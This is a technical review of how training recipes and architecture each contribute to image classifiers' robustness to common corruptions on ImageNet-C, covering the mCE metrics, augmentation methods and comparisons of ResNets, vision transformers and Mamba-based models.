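# Architecture or training recipe: what explains gains in image-corruption robustness

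## Corruption error, training recipes and the problem of confounding

Corruption robustness is the ability of an image classifier to keep naming objects correctly when noise, blur, bad weather or file compression degrades the picture. Researchers usually measure it on altered copies of photographs from ImageNet, a dataset with about 1.3 million training images and 50,000 validation images in 1,000 classes. Newer classifier designs tend to score better than older ones, but training methods have changed too, so it is often unclear which explains the improvement.

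One pair of models illustrates the difficulty. *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) compared ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, with DeiT-S, the small version of the vision transformer DeiT. They are similar in size, with about 25 million and 22 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) respectively. Their clean accuracy, the share of unmodified test images classified correctly, is also almost equal, at 76.9% for ResNet-50 and 76.8% for DeiT-S. On corrupted images, ResNet-50 scored 57.9 and DeiT-S 48.0 on what the paper labels mean corruption error (mCE), where lower is better.

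A convolutional network slides small learned filters across an image, so each layer combines information from neighbouring positions. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and uses an operation called self-attention to let every patch draw on every other patch in each layer. Bai and colleagues trained DeiT-S with a different optimizer, a different learning-rate schedule and three extra kinds of data augmentation, so the two scores alone don't show how much of the ten-point gap is due to the transformer and how much to its training. They addressed this mismatch in further experiments.

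### ImageNet-C and its error measures

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, created the standard test, ImageNet-C, by applying 15 types of corruption to the ImageNet validation images. The types fall into four groups:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom blur
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
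- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each corruption type comes at five severities, giving 75 altered versions of the validation set, or 3.75 million images. Corruptions that vary in real life also vary from image to image, so each image gets its own fog pattern, for example. The images are saved as lightly compressed JPEGs, so an image with Gaussian noise also has slight compression damage.

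The benchmark is meant to measure how well a classifier copes with corruptions it was not trained on. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the 15 types and ask researchers who do so to state it clearly. They allow other distortions in training, along with ordinary cropping and mirroring. They supply four further types for tuning (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation). The score reflects average performance over a fixed set of corruptions, so it does not measure adversarial robustness, which concerns the worst small change that an attacker could design against a particular classifier.

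Let $E^f_{s,c}$ be the error rate of classifier $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, counting only the classifier's first guess. The corruption error for that type is

$$CE^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

AlexNet, an early convolutional network from 2012, is the baseline because some corruptions are harder than others. For example, fog hides an object more often than a change in brightness does. The mCE is the average of the 15 corruption errors. Papers usually multiply it by 100, so AlexNet scores 100 by definition.

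A second measure looks at how far a classifier falls from its own starting point. Relative mCE replaces each error with the rise in error from clean to corrupted images:

$$\text{Relative } CE^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E^f_{s,c} - E^f_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c} - E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\right)}$$

The original paper prints this formula without the inner brackets, so it is unclear whether to subtract the clean error once or at every severity. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) includes the brackets, and only that version reproduces the published values.

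In fog, for example, AlexNet misclassifies 81.9% of images, averaged over the five severities, and ResNet-50 misclassifies about 54.1%, a figure recovered from its published corruption error. ResNet-50's corruption error is 54.1 / 81.9 = 0.66, or 66. On clean images, AlexNet has an error of 43.5% and ResNet-50 has one of 23.9%. Fog therefore raises the error by 38.4 points for AlexNet and 30.2 points for ResNet-50, which gives ResNet-50 a relative corruption error of 30.2 / 38.4 = 0.79, or 79. Both scores are below 100, so ResNet-50 does better than AlexNet on both measures.

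On JPEG compression, ResNet-50 again makes fewer mistakes than AlexNet, with a corruption error of 77. But here its error rises more from its clean level, by about 23 points compared with 17 for AlexNet, and its relative corruption error is 132. A network can thus have a better mCE because its clean accuracy is higher, even though it loses more accuracy to the corruption.

Dividing by AlexNet's errors also gives the corruptions different weights. AlexNet's average error is 56.5% on the brightness images and 92.3% on impulse noise. A one-point reduction in a new model's error therefore lowers its corruption error by 1.8 points for brightness and 1.1 points for impulse noise. Two models with the same average error can have different mCEs if their errors are spread differently across the corruptions.

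### When figures called mCE are not comparable

Some papers avoid confusion by reporting more than one measure or by naming them distinctly. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reports average accuracy and mCE in separate tables. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) reports average error alongside mCE, and adds that researchers have used slightly different processing pipelines for ImageNet-C. *AUGMIX* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) calls its results on smaller images "unnormalized corruption error" and keeps mCE for the version that divides by AlexNet's error.

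Papers do not all calculate mCE the same way. *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random Lp-norm Corruptions* (2023) uses a 100% error rate as its baseline and averages over 19 corruption types, so its mCE is a plain average error. Hendrycks and Dietterich explicitly allowed such a baseline, but it produces lower numbers than AlexNet normalization does for the same model.

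The opening figures very probably have this problem. *Towards Robust Vision Transformer* (2021) reports an mCE of 54.6 for a DeiT-S with 79.9% clean accuracy. Bai and colleagues trained a DeiT-S to the same clean accuracy in a longer experiment and report an mCE of 42.8. AlexNet's error, averaged over the 15 corruption types, is about 79%, so an mCE of 54.6 corresponds to an average error of about 43.1%, very close to Bai and colleagues' figure. Similarly, Hendrycks and Dietterich measured an mCE of 76.7 for ResNet-50, which corresponds to an average error of about 61%. The 57.9 in Bai and colleagues' comparison is much nearer to 61 than to 76.7. The documentation for their code, available through ecosyste.ms' *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, also describes the ImageNet-C result as an error rate and does not mention AlexNet.

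These figures most likely mean that ResNet-50 misclassified 57.9% of the corrupted images and DeiT-S 48.0%. They can be compared with each other because they come from the same evaluation, but not with an AlexNet-normalized mCE from another paper.

### The ingredients of a training recipe

A training recipe is everything about training except the architecture and the data. Most modern recipes rely heavily on augmentation, which alters the training images at random each time the network sees them. The oldest forms are the random crop, which cuts out part of the image and resizes it to the input size, and the horizontal flip, which mirrors it. Random erasing overwrites a randomly placed rectangle, so the network has to recognize the object from the rest of the image.

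Mixup blends two training images, $x_i$ and $x_j$, pixel by pixel, and blends their labels in the same proportion:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

Mixup blends two images and their labels in a proportion $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.7$, for example, a dog and a cat produce an overlaid image labeled 70% dog and 30% cat. The method draws a new $\lambda$ each time from a Beta($\alpha, \alpha$) distribution. When $\alpha$ is well below 1, most blends consist almost entirely of one image; when it equals 1, every proportion is equally likely. CutMix also combines two images, but it pastes a rectangle from one into the other without blending any pixels, and sets the label proportions by area.

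RandAugment picks operations, such as rotation, shearing or a change of contrast, at random from a fixed list and applies them in sequence. One setting controls the strength of all of them. Earlier methods searched for a good combination of operations and strengths, which took far more computation.

AugMix has two parts. The first produces a varied image that still resembles the original:

1. Choose one to three simple operations at random and apply them one after another. Do this for three separate chains, each starting from the original image.
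2. Average the three results with random weights that add up to one.
3. Blend that average with the original image, again in a random proportion.

A long chain of operations can distort an image beyond recognition, and the averaging and blending keep the result closer to the original. The second part is a consistency loss, a penalty on predictions that differ between versions of the same image. The procedure runs twice to give two altered versions, and the network produces class probabilities for each of them and for the original. If $p_0$, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are these three sets of probabilities and $M$ is their average, the penalty is the Jensen-Shannon divergence

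$$JS = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(KL[p_0 \| M] + KL[p_1 \| M] + KL[p_2 \| M]\right)$$

Here $KL$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The penalty is zero when the three predictions agree. Training adds a multiple of it to the ordinary classification loss on the original image. A paper that uses AugMix images without this consistency loss therefore tests only one of the method's two parts.

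Other ingredients do not alter the images themselves. Label smoothing discourages extreme confidence by softening the target. With a setting of 0.1 and 1,000 classes, the target is 0.9001 instead of 1 for the correct class and 0.0001 instead of 0 for every other class. Stochastic depth switches off randomly chosen blocks of layers during training, while shortcut connections carry the signal past them, and uses all the blocks at test time. Weight decay moves every weight slightly towards zero at each update, which discourages solutions that depend on very large weights. Repeated augmentation puts several differently altered copies of the same image in one batch, the group of images that the network processes before each update.

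The optimizer is the rule that turns errors into weight updates. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum moves the weights along a running average of recent gradients and uses one learning rate, or step size, for all weights. AdamW also keeps a running average, but scales each weight's step according to the recent size of that weight's gradients. Bai and colleagues point out that gradients in attention modules are highly unbalanced, which is one reason transformers usually need an optimizer of this kind. The schedule sets the number of epochs (passes through the training data) and how the learning rate changes during training. A step schedule cuts the rate sharply at fixed points, whereas a cosine schedule lowers it smoothly. Many recipes begin with a warm-up, a few epochs in which the rate rises from a low value.

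*ResNet strikes back* (Wightman, Touvron and Jégou, 2021) lists the settings of several training recipes side by side. The two most relevant here are the classic 90-epoch ResNet recipe and the recipe published with DeiT.

| Ingredient | Classic ResNet recipe | DeiT recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Epochs | 90 | 300 |
| Batch size | 256 | 1,024 |
| Batches processed | 450,000 | 375,000 |
| Optimizer | SGD with momentum | AdamW |
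| Learning rate | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Schedule | Divide by 10 every 30 epochs | 5 warm-up epochs, cosine decay |
| Weight decay | 0.0001 | 0.05 |
| Random crop and flip | Yes | Yes |
| RandAugment | No | Strength 9 |
| Mixup | No | α = 0.8 |
| CutMix | No | α = 1.0 |
| Random erasing | No | Probability 0.25 |
| Label smoothing | No | 0.1 |
| Stochastic depth | No | 0.1 |
| Repeated augmentation | No | Yes |

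Neither recipe includes AugMix. The DeiT recipe runs for more than three times as many epochs but processes fewer batches, because each batch is four times as large. The weight-decay values are not directly comparable, because common implementations of both optimizers multiply the decay by the learning rate, and the two learning rates differ by a factor of 100.

Bai and colleagues modified both recipes for the opening comparison and trained each model for 100 epochs. They trained ResNet-50 with SGD, a step schedule and no regularization beyond weight decay. They trained DeiT-S with AdamW, a cosine schedule, RandAugment, Mixup and CutMix, but removed random erasing, stochastic depth and repeated augmentation to avoid over-regularizing a short run. The two models therefore differed in optimizer, schedule and augmentation as well as architecture.

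### Accuracy as a function of architecture, training and noise

Wightman and colleagues describe the accuracy of a model as

$$\text{accuracy} = f(A, T, N)$$

where $A$ is the architecture, $T$ the training recipe and $N$ the measurement noise. They had clean accuracy in mind, but the same expression works for accuracy on corrupted images.

Training results are noisy because the initial weights and the order of the images are random. Wightman and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with 100 different random seeds and an otherwise identical recipe. Clean accuracy ranged from 79.50% to 79.98%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, so a difference of a few tenths of a point between two single runs may mean nothing. Their definition of noise also includes the upward bias that results when researchers try many settings and report the best result on the same test images. The spread across seeds may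 differ on ImageNet-C, but random seeds alone are very unlikely to produce a ten-point gap.

With noise set aside, the opening comparison has the form $f(A_2, T_2) - f(A_1, T_1)$, where $A_1$ is ResNet-50, $A_2$ is DeiT-S, and $T_1$ and $T_2$ are their recipes. It splits into two parts:

$$f(A_2,T_2) - f(A_1,T_1) = \left[f(A_2,T_2) - f(A_1,T_2)\right] + \left[f(A_1,T_2) - f(A_1,T_1)\right]$$

The first bracket is the effect of changing the architecture under the transformer's recipe. The second is the effect of giving that recipe to ResNet-50. The original comparison measures only their sum. A ten-point advantage could come entirely from the architecture, entirely from the recipe, or from a larger gain from one partly offset by a loss from the other. Separating the two effects requires training a ResNet-50 with the transformer's recipe.

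The training recipe is a confound in this comparison, meaning that it differs along with the architecture and could itself produce the observed effect. Model size and the amount of training data can be confounds too. Bai and colleagues kept the sizes close and trained both models on ImageNet alone, which removes those two explanations but leaves the recipe.

The split also depends on which missing combination a researcher trains. Training DeiT-S with the ResNet recipe would measure the architecture effect as $f(A_2,T_1) - f(A_1,T_1)$, which may differ from the effect under $T_2$. The difference between these two effects is the interaction between architecture and recipe. If the interaction is large, no single number describes what the architecture contributes. Wightman and colleagues would ideally compare architectures using the best recipe for each, but they regard finding those recipes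 as unrealistic in practice.

Clean accuracy needs separate treatment because it depends on both the architecture and the recipe, and researchers cannot set it directly. A model that makes fewer mistakes on all images will usually have a lower mCE, even if corruption reduces its accuracy by the same amount. Matching the recipes does not solve this, since one architecture may still be more accurate on clean images. Some studies therefore use a statistical correction called effective robustness, which compares a model's accuracy on altered images with the level that its clean accuracy predicts.

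The available studies fall into six designs, and each can answer a different question.

| Design | What researchers compare | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Released models | $f(A_2,T_2)$ with $f(A_1,T_1)$ | Which existing model performs better on corrupted images? |
| Recipe only | $f(A_1,T_2)$ with $f(A_1,T_1)$ | How much can training change the robustness of one architecture? |
| Matched recipe | $f(A_2,T_1)$ with $f(A_1,T_1)$ | Does the architecture matter under this particular recipe? |
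| Crossed | Every architecture with every recipe | Does the effect of the architecture depend on the recipe? |
| Correction for clean accuracy | Observed accuracy on altered images with the predicted level | Is the model more robust than its clean accuracy would suggest? |
| Component retest | Models with and without one component, under new training conditions | Does an earlier claim about that component hold up? |

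Differences in compute explain much of the choice between comparing released models and running a crossed design. Comparing released models requires no training. A crossed design with three architectures and four recipes requires 12 full training runs, before any repeats with different seeds. Wightman and colleagues report that a single 300-epoch run of ResNet-50 takes 55 hours on four graphics processors. At that rate, the 12 runs would take almost four weeks on the same machine.

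## Comparisons of released models trained in different ways

Because crossed designs take a lot of compute, much of the early evidence about transformers came from checkpoints that other teams had published. A checkpoint is a file of a model's trained weights, which anyone can download and run on ImageNet-C. Three studies from 2021 used checkpoints to argue that transformers withstand corruption at least as well as convolutional networks.

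### The 2021 comparisons

*Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2021) compared three sizes of the original Vision Transformer (ViT) with five sizes of ResNet. Each model was trained on one of three datasets: ordinary ImageNet, the larger ImageNet-21k with about 12.8 million images, or Google's JFT-300M with 300 million. Models trained on the two larger datasets were then trained further, or fine-tuned, on ordinary ImageNet.

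Which architecture did better depended on the choice of dataset. The table shows two of the larger models, ResNet-101x3 (101 layers of three times the usual width) and ViT-L/16 (a large ViT with patches 16 pixels wide). Accuracy on corrupted images covers the 15 standard corruption types and the four extra ones.

| Pretraining data | ResNet-101x3, clean | ViT-L/16, clean | ResNet-101x3, corrupted | ViT-L/16, corrupted |
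|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 80.3% | 76.5% | 53.4% | 49.3% |
| ImageNet-21k | 84.5% | 85.1% | 63.1% | 70.0% |
| JFT-300M | 86.3% | 87.1% | 69.2% | 76.1% |

On corrupted images, the ViT trailed the ResNet by four points after training on ImageNet alone, but led by seven after training on either larger dataset. Moving from ImageNet to JFT-300M added about 27 points for the ViT and 16 for the ResNet. Both gains are larger than the gap between the architectures in any row of the table, so the data mattered more than the architecture.

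Bhojanapalli and colleagues concluded that ViTs are at least as robust as ResNets when they have enough pretraining data. Convolution has a built-in assumption that neighbouring pixels are related, which helps when data is scarce, while transformers must learn such regularities. They also wrote that ViTs trained only on ImageNet are less robust than ResNets of comparable size, but their results are mixed. ViT-B/16, with 86 million parameters, scored 52.2% on corrupted images, ahead of a 45-million-parameter ResNet at 50.2% and a 207-million-parameter one at 51.1%.

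Paul and Chen (2021), in *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners*, made a stronger claim from much the same material. They compared ViT with Big Transfer (BiT), a family of enlarged ResNets. BiT's developers had also supplied the ResNets for Bhojanapalli and colleagues, so the two studies are not independent evidence. On AlexNet-normalized mCE, ViT-L/16 scored 45.5, BiT's ResNet-101x3 58.3, and an ordinary ResNet-50 76.7.

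Paul and Chen credited better pretraining and self-attention. They reasoned that attention to distant parts of an image should help a ViT classify it when part is missing, and tested this by masking random squares in 1,000 images. With half of each image masked, ViT-L/16's accuracy fell from 83% to 60.4% and BiT's from 79% to 52%. ViT's smaller drop fits their explanation, but the two models also differed in training, so the test has the same confound as the main comparison.

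Paul and Chen took their main clean accuracies from earlier papers, which gave 84.7% for BiT and 85.2% for ViT. In their masking test, BiT's accuracy on unmasked images was almost six points below its published figure, more than sampling error alone would explain. Their setup may have lowered BiT's accuracy, and if they also used it on ImageNet-C, part of ViT's lead there was already present on clean images.

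They named contrast as the one corruption where ViT did not do consistently better. But in their appendix, ViT-B/16 scored below all five BiT models on Gaussian, shot and impulse noise at the highest severity.

The lowest mCE in Paul and Chen's comparison was 28.3, for Noisy Student, a method that its developers applied to EfficientNet, a convolutional network. The method uses extra data, RandAugment and stochastic depth. Their figures therefore show a convolutional network with a strong training recipe well ahead of a ViT, and Paul and Chen attributed the Noisy Student result largely to training.

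Morrison, Gilby and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Corruption Robustness*, tested 20 checkpoints: four convolutional networks, 14 transformers and two MLP-Mixers. An MLP-Mixer combines information across image patches with ordinary fully connected layers instead of convolution or attention. Their "mCE" uses only severities 2 and 5 and does not divide by AlexNet's errors. They describe it as a sum and write its formula as a difference, but the reported values make sense only as an average error rate.

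| Model | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy | Average error at severities 2 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 26 | 76.0% | 65.5% |
| MLP-Mixer-B | 60 | 72.5% | 65.5% |
| ViT-B | 86 | 75.7% | 58.6% |
| DeiT-T | 5 | 71.9% | 60.1% |
| DeiT-S | 22 | 79.7% | 47.8% |
| Swin-T | 28 | 80.9% | 50.7% |
| Swin-L | 197 | 85.9% | 34.6% |

Swin is a transformer that computes attention within windows and shifts the windows between layers. Morrison and colleagues suspected that these shifts explained why Swin-L did best. They concluded that transformers are "inherently more robust" than ResNet-50 and the MLP-Mixers. They also saw lower error in models that relied more on shape than on texture, but with clear exceptions. For example, Swin-T relied on shape slightly less than ResNet-50 did, but its error was almost 15 points lower.

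### What differed besides the architecture

The studies behind the main pairings recorded little about training. Morrison and colleagues did not state the recipes of their checkpoints, so the DeiT-S entries below come from its published recipe, and the ResNet-50 entries are inferred from its clean accuracy of 76.0%, which is typical of the classic 90-epoch recipe. The input size for Paul and Chen is inferred from the number of operations they list for each model.

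| Comparison | Parameters (millions) | Pretraining data | Epochs | Augmentation | Input width (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhojanapalli and colleagues: ResNet-101x3 and ViT-L/16 | 401 and 307 | Same for both in each comparison | Not stated | Not stated | Mostly 384 |
| Paul and Chen: BiT and ViT-L/16 | 388 and 305 | ImageNet-21k for both | Not stated | Not stated | Probably 224 |
| Paul and Chen: ResNet-50 and ViT-L/16 | 26 and 305 | ImageNet; ImageNet-21k | Not stated | Not stated | Probably 224 for ViT |
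| Morrison and colleagues: ResNet-50 and ViT-B | 26 and 86 | Not stated | Probably 90; not stated | Probably crop and flip; not stated | Not stated |
| Morrison and colleagues: ResNet-50 and DeiT-S | 26 and 22 | ImageNet for both | Probably 90; 300 | Probably crop and flip; RandAugment, Mixup, CutMix and random erasing | Not stated |

The transformer is the larger model in two of these pairings. ViT-B has more than three times as many parameters as ResNet-50, and ViT-L/16 has about 12 times as many. Size alone can make a large difference. Among the ResNets that Bhojanapalli and colleagues tested after pretraining on ImageNet-21k, accuracy on corrupted images rose from 53.0% at 23 million parameters to 63.1% at 401 million. ViT-L/16 was also pretrained on roughly ten times as many images as the ResNet-50 it was compared with.

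The comparisons with BiT are fairer because the ViT is the smaller model and both were pretrained on the same dataset. But Paul and Chen acknowledged that ViT's developers used the Adam optimizer and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. BiT's developers used SGD with momentum and no dropout. Paul and Chen chose not to investigate how regularization affects robustness.

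DeiT-T provides the best evidence in these studies that transformers are more robust to image corruption. It has a fifth of ResNet-50's parameters and is four points less accurate on clean images, yet its error on corrupted images is five points lower. The stronger augmentation in the DeiT recipe could explain that result, though size and clean accuracy cannot.

Researchers often have to search for the information missing from such a table. *timm*, a widely used library of image models and the source of many checkpoints in these comparisons, has no central record of training details. To document the models in its experiments, *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) therefore drew on papers, code repositories, model cards and the library's source code. One ResNet-50 on its list was trained for 600 epochs with LAMB, an optimizer designed for large batches, so models that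 share the name "ResNet-50" can differ in robustness.

### What released models can and cannot show

Comparing released checkpoints helps people choose which model to download, because they will be using the architecture and its training together. It also tests each architecture with a recipe that its developers chose for it, whereas a shared recipe may suit one architecture better than another. Testing checkpoints takes little compute, so surveys can cover many models. Morrison and colleagues tested 20, and a later study tested more than a thousand.

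A checkpoint comparison measures only the combined effect of architecture and training recipe, so researchers go wrong when they attribute the result to one of them alone. Bai and colleagues called earlier comparisons unfair because the models differed in both scale and training. Testing more corruptions or more images cannot separate the effect of architecture from that of the recipe, and neither can adding more architectures if the newer ones generally come with newer recipes.

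Comparing checkpoints of a single architecture shows how much training can affect robustness. In *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025) tested 1,174 timm models on ImageNet images with and without added Gaussian noise. Five of the models are versions of ViT-B/16 that take images 224 pixels wide.

| Training of ViT-B/16 | Pretraining data | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with noise |
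|---|---|---|---|
| SAM | ImageNet | 80.2% | 57.1% |
| Original | ImageNet-21k | 81.8% | 60.9% |
| AugReg | ImageNet | 79.2% | 62.2% |
| AugReg | ImageNet-21k | 84.5% | 71.2% |
| AugReg2 | ImageNet-21k | 85.1% | 74.5% |

SAM (sharpness-aware minimization) is a training method that favors solutions where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. AugReg is a family of recipes with stronger augmentation and regularization, and AugReg2 is a later version. Accuracy under noise spans 17 points across models with the same architecture and input size. The original and AugReg versions that were both pretrained on ImageNet-21k differ by ten points under noise but by less than three on clean images. These figures cover one type of corruption, so they don't show how much the recipe affects accuracy on ImageNet-C as a whole.

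The 2021 ViT-B baseline from Morrison and colleagues is also in doubt. They measured a clean accuracy of 75.7%, six points below the original ViT-B/16 in this table. They may have used a different checkpoint or prepared the images differently, and either would affect their corruption results.

Input size also affects robustness. With 384-pixel inputs instead of 224-pixel ones, the original ViT-B/16 scored 2.4 points higher on clean images but six points lower under noise. Kim and colleagues' explanation is that shrinking an image with a suitable filter averages neighbouring pixels, which cancels some of their independent noise. But the AugReg version pretrained on ImageNet-21k lost only 0.3 points under noise with the larger input.

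Kim and colleagues chose many of their comparisons so that two checkpoints shared a training recipe and differed in only one setting, such as patch size. Such pairs make released models more informative about individual design choices, but developers rarely publish a ResNet and a transformer trained in exactly the same way.

### State-space models and other newer backbones

The same question has come up again with vision models based on Mamba, a state-space model originally developed for sequences such as text. A state-space model reads its input step by step and keeps a running summary, or hidden state:

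$$h_t = \bar{A}h_{t-1} + \bar{B}x_t, \qquad y_t = Ch_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the current input, $h_t$ the updated state and $y_t$ the output. The matrices $\bar{A}$, $\bar{B}$ and $C$ control what the model keeps, adds and passes on, and Mamba adjusts some of these settings to the input. The computation needed to process a sequence grows in proportion to its length, rather than with the square of its length as in full self-attention. VMamba applies the method to images by scanning their patches along four paths. MambaVision combines Mamba blocks with attention layers.

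In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models*, Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2024) compared visual state space models with Swin, ViT and ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network. They tested the models on 5,000 ImageNet validation images with 19 types of corruption. They expressed each model's errors as a percentage of ResNet-50's, so ResNet-50 scores 100 and lower scores are better.

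| Model family | Tiny | Small | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| VMamba | 65.0 | 53.1 | 53.8 |
| MambaVision, as published | 66.6 | 50.5 | 49.6 |
| MambaVision, recalculated | 73.5 | 67.3 | 60.4 |
| ConvNeXt | 67.6 | 59.5 | 56.9 |
| Swin | 77.9 | 63.0 | 65.0 |
| ViT | 153.7 | 79.3 | 42.3 |

The recalculated row is the mean of the results for the 19 individual corruptions in the paper's appendix. That mean matches the published score for every family except MambaVision, where it is much worse and moves MambaVision from ahead of ConvNeXt to behind it at all three sizes. On Gaussian noise, the tiny and small MambaVision models made more errors than ResNet-50, with scores of 115 and 110, while the corresponding VMamba models scored 57 and 38. The two families perform so differently that their shared use of Mamba cannot explain the results by itself.

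VMamba's lead over ConvNeXt does not depend on the disputed figures, but it is only about three points at the tiny and base sizes. Malik and colleagues did not match or list the training recipes. They suggested that the base ViT did best because it was pretrained on ImageNet-21k, but the smaller ViTs probably were too. The small ViT's clean accuracy is 81.4%, the same as that of the ImageNet-21k version Kim and colleagues tested, while the version trained only on ImageNet reached 78.8%. Pretraining therefore probably does not fully explain why the base model led while the smaller ones trailed. The size labels are also misleading, since a small ViT has 22 million parameters and a small Swin has 50 million.

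More recent comparisons vary in how much they hold constant. *Image-Scale Robustness and Visual Recognition Performance* (2026) measures how well 20 pretrained models, from ResNet-18 to ConvNeXt-Base, tolerate smaller images. It holds only the test conditions constant, using the same preprocessing for every model. It tests whether clean accuracy, parameter count or architecture best explains the differences, but leaves training recipe out of that comparison. *CNS-Bench* (2025), which tests models on gradually increasing changes to images, includes VMamba in an architecture comparison restricted to models trained with labels, which may still differ in augmentation and number of epochs. In a separate comparison of pretraining methods, it keeps the architecture fixed at ViT-B/16.

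*On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) compares ResNet and ViT versions of CLIP, a model that learns from images paired with text. OpenAI trained all of them on the same dataset, but they differ in input size as well as architecture, so the comparison only partly isolates the effect of architecture.

Convolutional networks remain competitive in newer tests. On corrupted images of handwritten Tamil characters, *uTHCD-C* (2026) reports a corruption error of 0.75 for ConvNeXt and 0.83 for Swin, relative to 1.00 for an older convolutional network. The scores are averaged over five splits of the data, which makes them less dependent on any one split but doesn't control for differences in how the models were pretrained.

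*MuonSSM* (2026) comes closest to isolating an architectural change. It replaces the Mamba blocks in MambaVision with a modified state-space block, leaves the attention layers and patch division unchanged, and follows the training schedule of earlier MambaVision work. The paper reports greater resilience to shifted images and attributes it to the new block. The aligned schedule supports that attribution much better than a comparison of unrelated checkpoints would, but the result covers only one kind of block in one model family.

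## Experiments that change only the recipe of one architecture

Released checkpoints of a single architecture can differ widely in robustness to noise, but their recipes usually differ in several ways at once. In a recipe-only experiment, researchers train the same network two or more times and change a chosen ingredient between runs. Most researchers use ResNet-50.

Even the plain network's mCE varies between papers. Atienza (2021), in *Improving Model Generalization by Agreement of Learned Representations from Data Augmentation*, reports 74.8 for a ResNet-50 with only standard augmentation, while Hendrycks and colleagues report 80.6 in their AugMix paper. The clean accuracies are much closer, at 76.8% and 76.1% respectively. Atienza trained for 270 epochs and counted random changes of color and lighting as standard augmentation, which may account for some of the difference. The mCE gap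 of almost six points is larger than many of the effects below, so it is safest to compare each modified network with the plain one from the same paper.

### Mixup and CutMix on ImageNet-C

Chun, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Evaluation on Robustness and Uncertainty of Regularization Methods*, trained ResNet-50 with 11 combinations of regularization methods that take little compute, plus a plain baseline. They trained for 300 epochs, following the schedule of the original CutMix experiments. Huang, Bao and colleagues (2023), in *IPMix*, made a similar comparison with 180 epochs. The table shows their results beside Atienza's. Cutout, like random erasing, blanks out part of each training image.

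| Training of ResNet-50 | Chun: clean | Chun: mCE | Atienza: clean | Atienza: mCE | Huang: clean | Huang: mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 76.3% | 77.6 | 76.8% | 74.8 | 76.1% | 78.6 |
| Cutout | 77.1% | 78.0 | 77.5% | 75.2 | 77.4% | 73.1 |
| Mixup | 77.4% | 71.9 | 78.2% | 69.9 | 77.3% | 76.5 |
| CutMix | 78.4% | 78.3 | 78.7% | 75.0 | 77.1% | 77.2 |

In both of the first two experiments, CutMix raised clean accuracy by about two points and made mCE slightly worse. Mixup raised clean accuracy less but lowered mCE by five or six points. CutMix therefore had both the higher clean accuracy and the higher corruption error, although across different architectures higher clean accuracy usually goes with lower corruption error.

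Huang and colleagues found a much smaller gain from Mixup, 2.1 points, and a surprisingly large gain from Cutout. Their initial learning rate was 0.01, a tenth of Atienza's, and CutMix also helped their clean accuracy less than in the other two experiments. Their schedule may have been a poor fit for the mixing methods, but that would not explain Cutout's large gain.

In Atienza's results for individual corruptions, Mixup lowered the corruption error from 65.2 to 54.5 for contrast and from 73.0 to 62.7 for frost, but only from 91.0 to 90.2 for glass blur. Overlaying two photographs tends to reduce contrast, so some of the gain may arise because the augmentation resembles the test. CutMix did better than plain training on brightness and pixelation but worse on all three types of noise. For impulse noise, its corruption error was 81.8, compared with 76.5 for the plain network.

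Chun and colleagues lowered mCE to 69.14 by adding label smoothing to Mixup. They compared this with the best published result at the time, 69.3 for a ResNet-50 trained on stylized images. Stylized training uses a second network to repaint each photograph in the style of an artwork, which preserves the outlines of objects but replaces their texture. It requires much computation in advance, followed by further training on ordinary photographs, whereas Mixup and label smoothing add almost no computation.

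The two methods differ by 0.16 points on corrupted images, which is too little to rank them. They differ more clearly in clean accuracy, which is 77.6% for Mixup with label smoothing and 74.9% for the stylized network. Hendrycks and colleagues' version of stylized training improved on their plain network by 7.3 points, almost the same as the 7.4 points between the original stylized network, at 69.3, and the standard baseline of 76.7. Their version's score was worse, at 73.3, but so was their plain network's.

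### AugMix, NoisyMix and combinations of methods

AugMix has a larger effect. In Hendrycks and colleagues' experiments, it lowered mCE from 80.6 to 68.4 and raised clean accuracy from 76.1% to 77.6%. They trained the AugMix network for 180 epochs and the plain one probably for 90, so the two networks probably differ in training length as well as augmentation. Huang and colleagues, who report 180 epochs for their ResNet-50 training, found a similar drop, from 78.6 to 68.5.

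Hendrycks and colleagues separated the parts of AugMix on CIFAR-100-C. This benchmark applies the 15 corruptions to CIFAR-100, a dataset of images 32 pixels wide in 100 classes, and researchers usually report the plain average error. A Wide ResNet, which is a ResNet with more filters per layer, misclassified 53.3% of the corrupted images after standard training. The other versions did as follows:

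| Training of the Wide ResNet | Error on CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|
| One randomly chosen chain of operations per image | 43.6% |
| The same, with the consistency loss | 40.8% |
| Blended chains, without the consistency loss | 39.8% |
| Full AugMix | 35.9% |

More than half of the 17-point improvement came simply from applying varied random operations. Blending the chains and penalizing inconsistent predictions each helped further.

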